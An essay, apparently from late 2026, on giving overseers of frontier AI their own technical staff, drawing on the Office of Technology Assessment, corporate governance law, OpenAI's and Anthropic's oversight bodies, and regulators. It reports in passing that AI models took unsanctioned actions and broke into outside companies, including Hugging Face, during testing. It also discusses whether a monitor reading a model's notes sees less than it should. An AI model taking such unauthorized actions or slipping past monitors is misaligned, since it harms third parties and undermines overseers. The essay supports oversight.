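The complaint that OTA was slow was largely fair. Most of its major studies took one to two years, and Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House Committee on Science, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. OTA's defenders replied that careful work takes time and that its staff also gave briefings and testimony, more than once a week in the busiest periods. They added that the reports stayed useful for years. OTA reissued its 1975 study of tanker safety in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which shows that the study was good but also that a good study can go unused for 15 years. Much of the delay came from the panels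 and outside reviews that made people trust the reports, so OTA could not have become much faster without losing some of that trust.

Later events weakened the charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Packard said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, could do the same work. But the Research Service mostly answers questions within hours, days or weeks, and GAO was an organization of auditors. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, usually try to agree on a recommendation, while many members of Congress want to see the options and choose for themselves. If other agencies had been doing OTA's job, they would presumably have kept doing it after OTA closed. Congress did use the Academies more for a short time, but then returned to its earlier pattern, and GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002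 to 2019, fewer than one a year.

Whether OTA was partisan is harder to judge. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that OTA was obsessed with proving Reagan wrong about missile defense. But in 1995 Curt Weldon, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on military research, told the House that OTA's studies had supplied much of the case for adding $800 million to missile defense. Republicans who had served on the board, including Houghton and Senators Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley, fought to keep the office. People who had worked closely with OTA generally trusted it, whatever their party. In a report for the Wilson Center, Richard Sclove made the subtler criticism that OTA's reports looked more objective than any such report can be, because somebody has to decide which effects to study and which options to list.

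OTA's most serious design flaw was probably that so few people could use it. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's opening until 1995, so a House Republican who wanted a study needed a Democratic chair to request it. In practice, the chair and the senior minority member usually made requests together, but most members never made one. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that OTA closed for lack of demand.

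I would not put all of the closure down to that, though a narrow following made it easier.

Congress could have fixed OTA's slowness and narrow following by amending the act. Instead, the leadership closed the office through the spending bill, bypassing the committees that oversaw it. Closing OTA saved little, since it was one-twentieth the size of GAO, but it let the new majority show that it would cut its own staff first. The same majority cut House committee staffs by about a third.

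### What Congress has now

GAO tried its first technology assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and similar measurements to identify people at the border. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team started with 49 people and planned to grow to between 100 and 140.

GAO now works on AI. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, explains how AI helps both attackers and defenders. In one example, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services in a widespread attack on poorly protected devices. GAO took its examples from industry reporting, which is reasonable for a survey of the field but leaves Congress relying on what companies choose to publish. GAO also plans to hire AI experts under its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, as Will (2026) reported in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts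 in coming years*.

The team depends on GAO's funding. In 2025 House lawmakers tried and failed to cut that funding nearly in half, according to ArcaMax. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reported that GAO officials feared losing technology assessment altogether. GAO has asked for $860 million for fiscal 2027, which would still leave it with about 10 percent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024.

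The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the team into law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* would give it a separate budget line and independence in its research. The commission's companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a congressional science adviser to direct members' questions to the right agency and research those that no agency covers.

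Others want OTA back. The House approved $6 million for it in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). That is less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation.

On October 29, 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities or industry for up to a year (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, 2026). The bill specifies no funding, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

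According to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), AI companies' lobbyists are circulating draft bills, including one that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Members of Congress should be able to ask an office like the OTA, rather than the lobbyists, which past incidents would have met that threshold or what a lower one would cost.

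### What an AI company's board could copy

A board could borrow OTA's way of presenting a decision. Suppose a company wants to release a model in ten days, on evidence as mixed as it was for GPT-6 Astra. The staff might give the directors a page like this, with invented details:

| Option | What the evidence establishes | What experts dispute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on schedule | Flags fell by half in the company's simulation | Whether the model behaves better or the monitor sees less | No delay, but a later withdrawal would be expensive |
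| Release to 200 vetted customers first | Staff can review these customers' logs every day | Whether other users would behave like them | Three weeks of lost sales |
| Wait and recount the flags from the model's actions | The logs exist, and two engineers could do it in a week | Whether the monitor missed actions as well as notes | Up to a week's delay |

Because the page contains no recommendation, the directors can't simply approve what their engineers advise. They would still depend on the engineers to list the right options, as McNamara depended on his analysts. An advisory panel helps because a panelist who disagrees with the staff can propose an option they left out. An AI company's panel might include someone from the safety team, an outside evaluator who has criticized the company, a security specialist, and someone who deploys the model in a hospital or a bank. The board should appoint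 the panel in advance, since finding the right people takes longer than most release decisions.

Temporary appointments suit AI even better than they suited OTA. Few permanent employees could stay expert in cyberattacks, biology and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and a specialist may be willing to leave a university for a year but not permanently. But OTA kept a majority of its researchers on longer appointments, so it had staff who remembered the last study and knew how Congress worked.

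OTA's balanced governance is harder to copy, because company directors don't belong to two parties of equal strength. The balance was meant to stop one faction from controlling which questions were studied. A company board can largely prevent that by letting any director request a study, even a director the chair would prefer to ignore. The board should also stay out of hiring analysts and choosing panelists, as OTA's board learned to do.

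OTA's timetable would be too slow for release decisions, which may take days or weeks. A study that takes a year would have to start before anyone knows which model it will apply to. The staff could spend those months on questions that come up with every release, such as how far to trust a monitor that reads a model's notes, and then write a short memo applying the answer to the model at hand. OTA sometimes worked this way. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, it delivered its analysis of the country's energy future in installments while Congress was still making decisions.

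OTA also lacked the access that a board's staff would need. Federal agencies had to give it information on request, and its board could subpoena documents by majority vote. But its analysts had no standing right to go into a company and examine its systems, and the act barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. OTA could therefore explain a dispute about whether a technology worked but could not run the test that might settle it, whereas a board's staff would have to do both, often in the same week.

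OTA also published nearly everything except its classified work, so outsiders could find its mistakes. The Pentagon's experts could criticize Carter's paper because they could read it. A memo to an AI company's board will usually stay secret, and the only people able to criticize it may be the managers whose model it concerns. The board could ask two outside reviewers to read each major memo under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the longer studies after removing the company's secrets.

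## Setting up a staff for a board or trust

No law gives an AI company's board its own staff the way the 1972 act gave one to Congress. A board or trust that wants one has to write it into the company's charter, a committee's rules or a contract. Lawyers have proposed something similar for ordinary companies for more than fifty years, mostly without success.

### From Goldberg to the "board suite"

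Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, was an outside director of the airline TWA, meaning he sat on its board but didn't work for the company. He concluded that outside directors couldn't do what the law expected of them, because they met for a few hours at a time and knew only what management told them. He asked TWA to form a committee of outside directors that could hire its own experts and report regularly to the full board. TWA refused, and in October 1972 he resigned and made his case in the New York Times.

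His complaint became more relevant as outsiders replaced executives on American boards. Many directors in 1972 were executives of the company. Most are now outsiders, who can judge a chief executive more freely than his subordinates could but know much less about the business. Law professors Kobi Kastiel and Yaron Nili argued in *"Captured Boards"* (2017) that management can capture even independent directors by being their only source of information. They proposed a "board suite", an office of analysts and advisers who would work for the outside directors as the rest of headquarters works for the executives.

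Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon went further in *Board 3.0* (2019), proposing that some directors study the company far more intensively than part-timers can, as directors appointed by private-equity funds already do. These directors would have supporting analysts and a large reward in long-term stock. The analysts would suit an AI company, but the stock could do harm, because a director whose fortune depends on the share price has a reason to want a release to go ahead.

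Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a more conventional arrangement, in which internal auditors would report to the board, check whether the company's risk management works, and give whistleblowers somebody to contact. The profession already has standards and training, so a company could start quickly. Schuett accepts that auditors may miss bad practices or come under the influence of the managers they audit. Another limit is that internal auditors usually examine procedures more than particular models.

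A proposal published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, would insulate a company's existing safety unit from the chief executive. The unit would still be judging its own safeguards, but the proposal would work well alongside a separate staff for the board, because engineers who needn't fear the chief executive will answer that staff's questions more freely.

Very few public companies have built anything like a board suite, so the case for one rests mainly on argument and on the precedents from government.

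### What the law already allows

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, gave audit committees much of what Goldberg had asked for. The audit committee of a listed company may hire lawyers and other advisers whenever it thinks it needs them. The company must provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee", so managers can't refuse to pay. Committees mostly use this power to hire law firms and forensic accountants when something has gone wrong, but the act doesn't stop them from keeping advisers on permanently.

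However, an audit committee oversees accounting, and the act has no provision for a committee that reviews AI models. It also covers only listed companies. OpenAI isn't one yet, and Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq in October 2026. The board of either company could vote to copy the act's wording into the rules of its safety committee.

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law protects directors about equally whether they rely in good faith on managers or on the board's own engineers. Directors who only want to avoid liability therefore gain little from hiring a staff.

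Directors have more reason to hire a technical staff under a different rule. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes gave no sign that anyone had told the directors. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for the risks that matter most to their business. Regular reports from managers would probably satisfy that duty, so the case doesn't require an AI company to hire anyone. But directors who hear about safety only when managers choose to raise it risk a similar lawsuit.

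A Delaware director can also inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Trustees who aren't directors have much weaker rights. A trust that holds stock can ask for records as a stockholder, but since Delaware amended its law in 2025, those records have mostly been limited to formal documents, such as minutes and the materials the board received.

### OpenAI: the rights exist, but the staff may not

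OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has unusually strong rights on paper. They come from the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of that company. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, not what shareholders stand to gain.

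Paragraph 9 of the memorandum makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit and requires the company to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board but entitles the chair to attend all its meetings and receive all the safety information it receives. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority.

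The chair's right to information covers only what managers have passed to the company's board, and managers don't normally send a board raw test logs.

Paragraph 13 could fill the gap. It requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including employees, advanced research, AI models and technical support. If the two sides disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit board's view prevails. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, the body that needs the help decides how much it needs. The company can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent, but it could still argue about the terms of access, which have to preserve the value of its intellectual property.

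But the nonprofit's board and the company's board have nearly the same members. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed ten directors of the nonprofit, nine of whom, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The coalition counted six directors, including Altman, with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. So if the SSC asked for twenty engineers and the company offered two, Altman would be among the people settling the dispute. The nonprofit's board could avoid this by delegating decisions about oversight resources to the SSC.

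Employees on loan from the company would also fail the tests of independence, since they would eventually return to managers who decide their pay and promotion. The SSC would do better to hire its own engineers with the Foundation's money and use paragraph 13 to get them access to models, logs and computers. The Foundation can afford it. Its stake in OpenAI is worth around $200 billion, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Eight engineers, at an assumed and generous $2 million each, would take 1.6 percent of that $1 billion.

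As of September 2026, there was no public evidence that it had hired any. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only that March, for grantmaking and general operations. One of those hires was Wojciech Zaremba, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the Foundation's work on AI resilience. His hiring suggests that the Foundation can attract technical people when it wants them. The agreement meant to carry out paragraph 13 isn't public, so the SSC may be getting help that outsiders can't see.

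In 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", which is an odd description of a body whose committee can stop a release. His answer gives some idea of how OpenAI's leaders view oversight staff, but the question was about research, so it doesn't prove that he sees no need for them.

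More encouragingly, Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified that nobody pushed back when the committee formally asked for its two delays. The company may respect the committee, or the delays may have made little difference to it. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't said which models were delayed or what the committee was worried about. The committee's approval right also covers only "safety and security" decisions, and OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions count as those.

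In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), another member of the SSC, put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, but stressed that these numbers only roughly express his beliefs. He also thought that AI might be able to do all AI research within several months to several years, and that progress could then become extremely fast. If he is even roughly right, the SSC needs to start recruiting before a crisis.

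Christiano's appointment may also fulfill OpenAI's promise in paragraph 14 that, within a year, a second director would join the SSC's chair in serving only on the nonprofit's board. In his statement, Christiano mentions only that board. If he doesn't join the company's board, he and Kolter would be the only two directors without a duty to both the nonprofit and the company.

OpenAI also promised to report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first report when the coalition wrote, eleven months after the restructuring closed in late October 2025. The coalition asked for specific numbers on the SSC's funding, people and access to OpenAI's technology, which would be easy to provide. If OpenAI wrote only that the committee "has the resources it needs", the public would learn little, since every overseer is supposed to have them.

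### Anthropic: a trust that chooses directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can't halt a release, but the directors it elects can. It elects them through its Class T stock. The stock carries no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally and no right to any of the company's money, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public.

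Accounts differ on how much more the trust can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a trust that can block major decisions. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in 2023, it mentioned only a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a LessWrong contributor who read the charter in force in early October, gives two examples of such actions, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. If the trust has only a right to notice, it would have to stop such a transfer through its directors.

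This only works if the trust fills its board seats. It has the right to elect four of the seven directors, but loops found one of those seats still empty in October, five months after Jay Kreps resigned. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

In late October, the trust had four members and one vacancy (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs a global health organization. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. Chris Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense. He will know how to question an experiment, but none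 of the four has made a career in AI research. One of the first trustees in 2023, Christiano, had. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

A staff would help with that, provided the trustees could pay for it and it had access to relevant information. When Anthropic appointed Bernanke, it said that trustees receive compensation but no share of the profits. The trust's stock earns nothing, so any money for engineers has to come from Anthropic or a donor. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, could sell or borrow against some of its shares.

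The terms on information, money and advisers belong in the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private for three years. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreement is now among the exhibits to the S-1. Someone judging the trust should check whether the agreement gives the trustees a budget they control and a right to request information as well as receive notices. A clause that only allows the trustees to hire advisers would help much less, because it wouldn't make the company pay those advisers or talk to them.

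The trustees also published two pages of commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which measures the company's progress against five goals, the first being that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The rest of the assessment is Anthropic's own, and with two engineers the trustees could check some of it before they comment. For example, according to the foreword, cyberdefenders using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. An engineer could pick 200 of them at random and ask the software's maintainers how many were real and how many were serious.

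For decisions about particular models, a staff is probably better placed under the board's safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, names the committee's two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, and as directors they have a legal right to the company's records. But neither is an AI researcher, and Narasimhan has a very large company to run. The engineers could work for the committee, while the trust approved their head and met that person several times a year without managers or directors present. The trustees would then have some evidence for their main decision, whether the directors they elected are doing the job.

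The trust's position isn't perfectly secure. From the start, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, under what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions. The required majority rises over time, as the company's outside lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). After the share sale, the seven co-founders will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. A staff that reported only to the trust could disappear if the trust lost its powers, which is another reason to write the staff into the company's own rules as well.

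### Money the company can't take back

Meta's Oversight Board shows how a company can fund a body that judges it without controlling that body's money from month to month. The board reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019, Meta put $130 million, intended to last about six years, into an irrevocable trust. It added another $150 million in 2022. Trustees manage the money, and a separate company employs the staff. The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026) expressly allows the trustees to hire help, pay the trust's expenses and vote on what the separate company does.

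Advance funding protects a staff from a sudden dispute with the company, but the company can still decide not to renew it. If Meta disliked an Oversight Board ruling, it couldn't stop staff salaries that year, but it decides whether to add more money when the existing funds run out. The board cut jobs in 2024.

An AI company could easily afford the same arrangement. Employing the eight hypothetical engineers for three years would cost $48 million. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so Anthropic could pay the full amount in advance with about 0.04 percent of its cash.

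### What to put in the rules

The overseer should appoint the head of the staff, and no company manager should vote on the appointment. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should choose, because Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on the nonprofit's full board. At Anthropic, the safety and risk committee could choose with the trust's consent. The board's nominating committee would be a poor choice, since it includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

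The staff's budget should cover several years and have a minimum that managers can't reduce, to prevent cuts like those at the Pentagon's testing office. It should also include a reserved share of the company's computers.

Only the overseer should be able to dismiss the head of the technical staff or change the head's pay. Dismissing the head shouldn't be too hard, though, because bad engineers can leave an overseer worse off than having none. A fixed term helps, since the overseer can let a weak head go at the end of the term without having to prove misconduct.

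The rules must set a deadline for the company to hand over documents and specify who decides whether it can refuse a request. If that is the company's general counsel, the staff will get only what management is willing to give them. A company that shares its lawyers' advice with outsiders, such as the staff of a separate trust, may lose the right to keep that advice out of court. The clause below therefore lets the company withhold the advice, but not the facts it was about.

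> **Technical staff of the Committee.** The Committee appoints the Head of Technical Staff for a term of three years, which it may renew. No officer or employee of the Company takes part in the decision. The Head hires, directs and dismisses the other staff. Only the Committee may set the Head's pay or dismiss the Head, and it must give its reasons in writing. The Committee sets the staff's budget, which may not fall below $[amount] a year, adjusted for inflation. The Company keeps three years of that budget in an account that only the Committee controls. Within one working day of a request, the Company gives the staff any document, log, code, test result or model that bears on safety or security, and enough computing power to examine it. The Company may withhold legal advice but not the underlying facts, and must list what it withholds. If the Company objects to a request, it explains why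 to the Committee within one working day, and the Committee's decision is final. Any employee may speak to the staff in private, and the Company may not penalize anyone for doing so. The Company may change this clause only with the Committee's written consent.

The sixth point works best if the committee announces in advance that it won't approve a release while a request is outstanding. The SSC already does something close to this when it delays a model by requesting more data.

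A trust can use the same text with "the Trustees" in place of "the Committee", but the company has to sign it, because the trustees' own rules can't require the company's engineers to hand over a log.

### Would managers stop talking to the board?

Managers have objected to such staffs since Goldberg's day. They argue that a board with its own experts becomes a second management team, which questions every decision without being responsible for any. Executives then treat directors as opponents, sending them carefully worded papers through the lawyers and no longer mentioning the half-formed worries that a good director most needs to hear.

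The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira formalize this argument in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), which models a chief executive who knows things the board doesn't. If he shares them, the directors can give him better advice, but they can also see more clearly when to overrule him. The more independent the board, the more he risks by being open, so he tells it less. Shareholders can then be better off with a board that is friendlier to him.

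That result depends on the chief executive controlling the information. A staff with its own access to the logs weakens that control, but the board can still end up knowing less if managers become much less open. Suppose managers now volunteer 60 percent of what the committee ought to know, and a new staff would find half of whatever they leave out. If managers then volunteer only a share *v*, the committee learns *v* + 0.5(1 − *v*). That equals 60 percent when *v* is 20 percent, so managers would have to hold back more than two-thirds of what they used to share for the committee to know less than it did before.

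If the engineers find only a fifth of what managers leave out, the committee is worse off than with no staff once managers volunteer less than 50 percent of the facts, which could easily happen after one bad argument. The calculation also overstates how much the staff would find, because it assumes that hidden facts are as easy to find as any others, and people usually hide things that are hard to find.

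The objection is strongest where the information exists only in people's heads. A chief executive who wonders aloud whether to buy a competitor may well stop doing so in front of an investigator, and no log will record his thinking. Safety decisions leave more evidence, such as test results, transcripts and alerts, which exist whether or not anyone is candid. The staff should mostly rely on those records. The clause above gives them no right to papers on pricing, hiring or acquisitions, unless those bear on safety or security.

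Some of the most useful warnings begin as an engineer's feeling that a result looks wrong. Engineers could find it easier to raise such a doubt with the committee's staff than with a manager whose product it might delay, because the staff have no product to ship and no say over anyone's promotion. Whether engineers do so will depend a good deal on how the staff treat the first few who try. If a memo to the board quotes the first engineer by name, others probably won't come forward.

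## Setting up a staff for a regulator

A public agency with a legal right to see a company's records can do so without a signed agreement, but it needs people who can understand the records. It can employ its own engineers, hire consultants for a particular case, or license private firms to examine the companies and employ only enough engineers of its own to check those firms.

### Employ, hire or license

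Engineers on an agency's payroll get to know a company's systems over several model releases, and the agency can send them to look at something the same day. But the agency has to pay them government salaries even in quiet months, and a new agency may need a year or more to build a team. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the US government's AI testing center would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, or $84 million to be properly equipped.

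Consultants can start sooner and cost nothing between cases. They suit narrow questions, such as whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. However, each new consultant has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and someone at the agency must know what to ask. Conflicts of interest are also common, because the people who know most about AI usually work with the companies that build it. In October 2026, for example, the data company Scale released a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the US center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which trains its own models, has owned 49 percent of Scale since 2025. The test may still be good, but an agency would want its own engineers to check it before using it to judge Meta.

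Licensing gives an agency the most capacity for its money, since the companies pay the private firms directly. It takes the longest to set up, because someone has to write the rules and the firms have to qualify. The agency also learns about the models second-hand, which is much the same problem a board has with its managers.

### What exists in late 2026

The table covers the main public bodies that watch frontier AI developers in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

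| Body | Since | People | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing center (CAISSI) | 2023, under an earlier name | A small team | $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026 | With the company's consent |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year | With the company's consent |
| European AI Office | 2024; enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, many on other work, plus a panel of up to 60 outside experts | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand it, and fine a company that refuses |
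| California's emergency office and attorney general, under SB 53 | January 2026 | The law creates no engineering staff | State budget | Receive reports; the law gives no right to test models |
| New York's AI office, under the RAISE Act | January 2027, when the law takes effect | Not yet in operation | Part of the state's financial regulator | Will receive reports and can write rules |

Only the European AI Office has both engineers and a legal right to examine a model. It can require a company to hand over documents. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself, through the company's ordinary interface or with deeper access, including to the source code. It may also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A formal alert from its scientific panel can prompt an investigation. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent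 of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The British institute has no such power, but it has a large technical staff, and companies have let it test models before release. It documented the 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models. In California, developers must report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives neither office an engineer who could tell whether a report is complete. So far, technical staff with voluntary access have probably found out more than officials with legal powers but no engineers.

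But voluntary access lets the company decide which version of a model the testers see, how long they have, and whether to invite them back. An institute that expects to ask for access to the next model therefore has some reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

### The American center

The American center shows how little protection a body has when no law establishes it. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that Congress has neither authorized the center by statute nor funded it adequately. The paper also puts the top of the federal pay scale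 at around $250,000. At that rate, 40 salaries would use up a $10 million budget, with nothing left for computers.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI, the US center for AI safety, and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of the center's parent institute, took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed.

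In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information). Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report there informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president would bring the center attention and money. Both could happen, and an engineer's finding is less useful to Congress if an official who wants good news can block its publication.

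In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than IFP's estimate for even a limited center. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Whatever amount the bill authorizes, Congress would still have to vote separately each year to provide the money.

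### The attorney general's experts

Paragraph 20 of California's memorandum with OpenAI lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review certain transactions.

Paragraph 19 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors or materially weakens its special shares, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. The notice must include all material facts. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, which gives OpenAI a reason to be thorough, since an omission could delay the deal.

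Twenty-one days is still very little time to find experts, check them for conflicts and have them study a complicated transaction. The attorney general should therefore put experts under contract in advance, which the memorandum appears to allow. But the nonprofit reimburses only the costs of a review, so the state would probably have to pay any retainer between transactions.

The list also omits OpenAI's promise to warn the attorney general before it materially changes the authority of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). That promise is in a different paragraph, so it doesn't come with the right to bill OpenAI for experts. If OpenAI proposed to narrow the committee's veto, the attorney general could hire engineers to assess the change, but California would have to pay them.

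### Licensed verifiers

The main alternative to a large government staff is for the government to license private bodies to examine the largest AI developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license and supervise these bodies, called Independent Verification Organizations.

A developer would need a verifier if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The process would work as follows:

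1. An organization applies for a license with a plan that describes its tests, its methods and the qualifications of its staff. The under secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer retains a licensed verifier and gives it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report.
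3. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the developer simultaneously, so managers can't ask for changes before the government sees it.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

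Several of these rules are better than what boards have now. The verifier must look at how a company uses models internally, which is important because the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing. The verifier also has a strong reason to write down the problems it finds, because it can lose its license if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

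Other parts of the bill are weaker. The developer picks which licensed verifier to use, and presumably pays it, so a verifier known for being difficult may get less work. The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. It also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits, with an exception for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since no small research group could insure itself against a catastrophe, but protection this broad leaves losing the license as the main penalty for careless work.

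Supporters see the market as an advantage. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes licensed verifiers, and Gillian Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), they argued that steady demand would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. They also pointed out that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies, but Anthropic found out only months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. A verifier reading those records might have found the break-ins sooner, though it would have had to look for something Anthropic had missed.

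Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes the bill because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. Verifiers could change their tests as models change, and the under secretary would have to revoke the license of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete. An agency with its own engineers could also update its tests, so this is an argument against rigid rules more than for private verifiers.

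*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades outside audits of AI companies on four levels, by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first level, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more private information and examine the whole company as well as particular models. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible, so no regulator can get that much certainty yet, whoever does the audit.

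The paper also recommends rules on matters the FRONTIER Act leaves open, including standard contracts that would stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. It proposes that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically once the facts behind them change. Otherwise, a six-monthly report could be out of date the week after it appears. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be likely to get auditing work. Their proposals could still be right, and most would make auditors' work harder.

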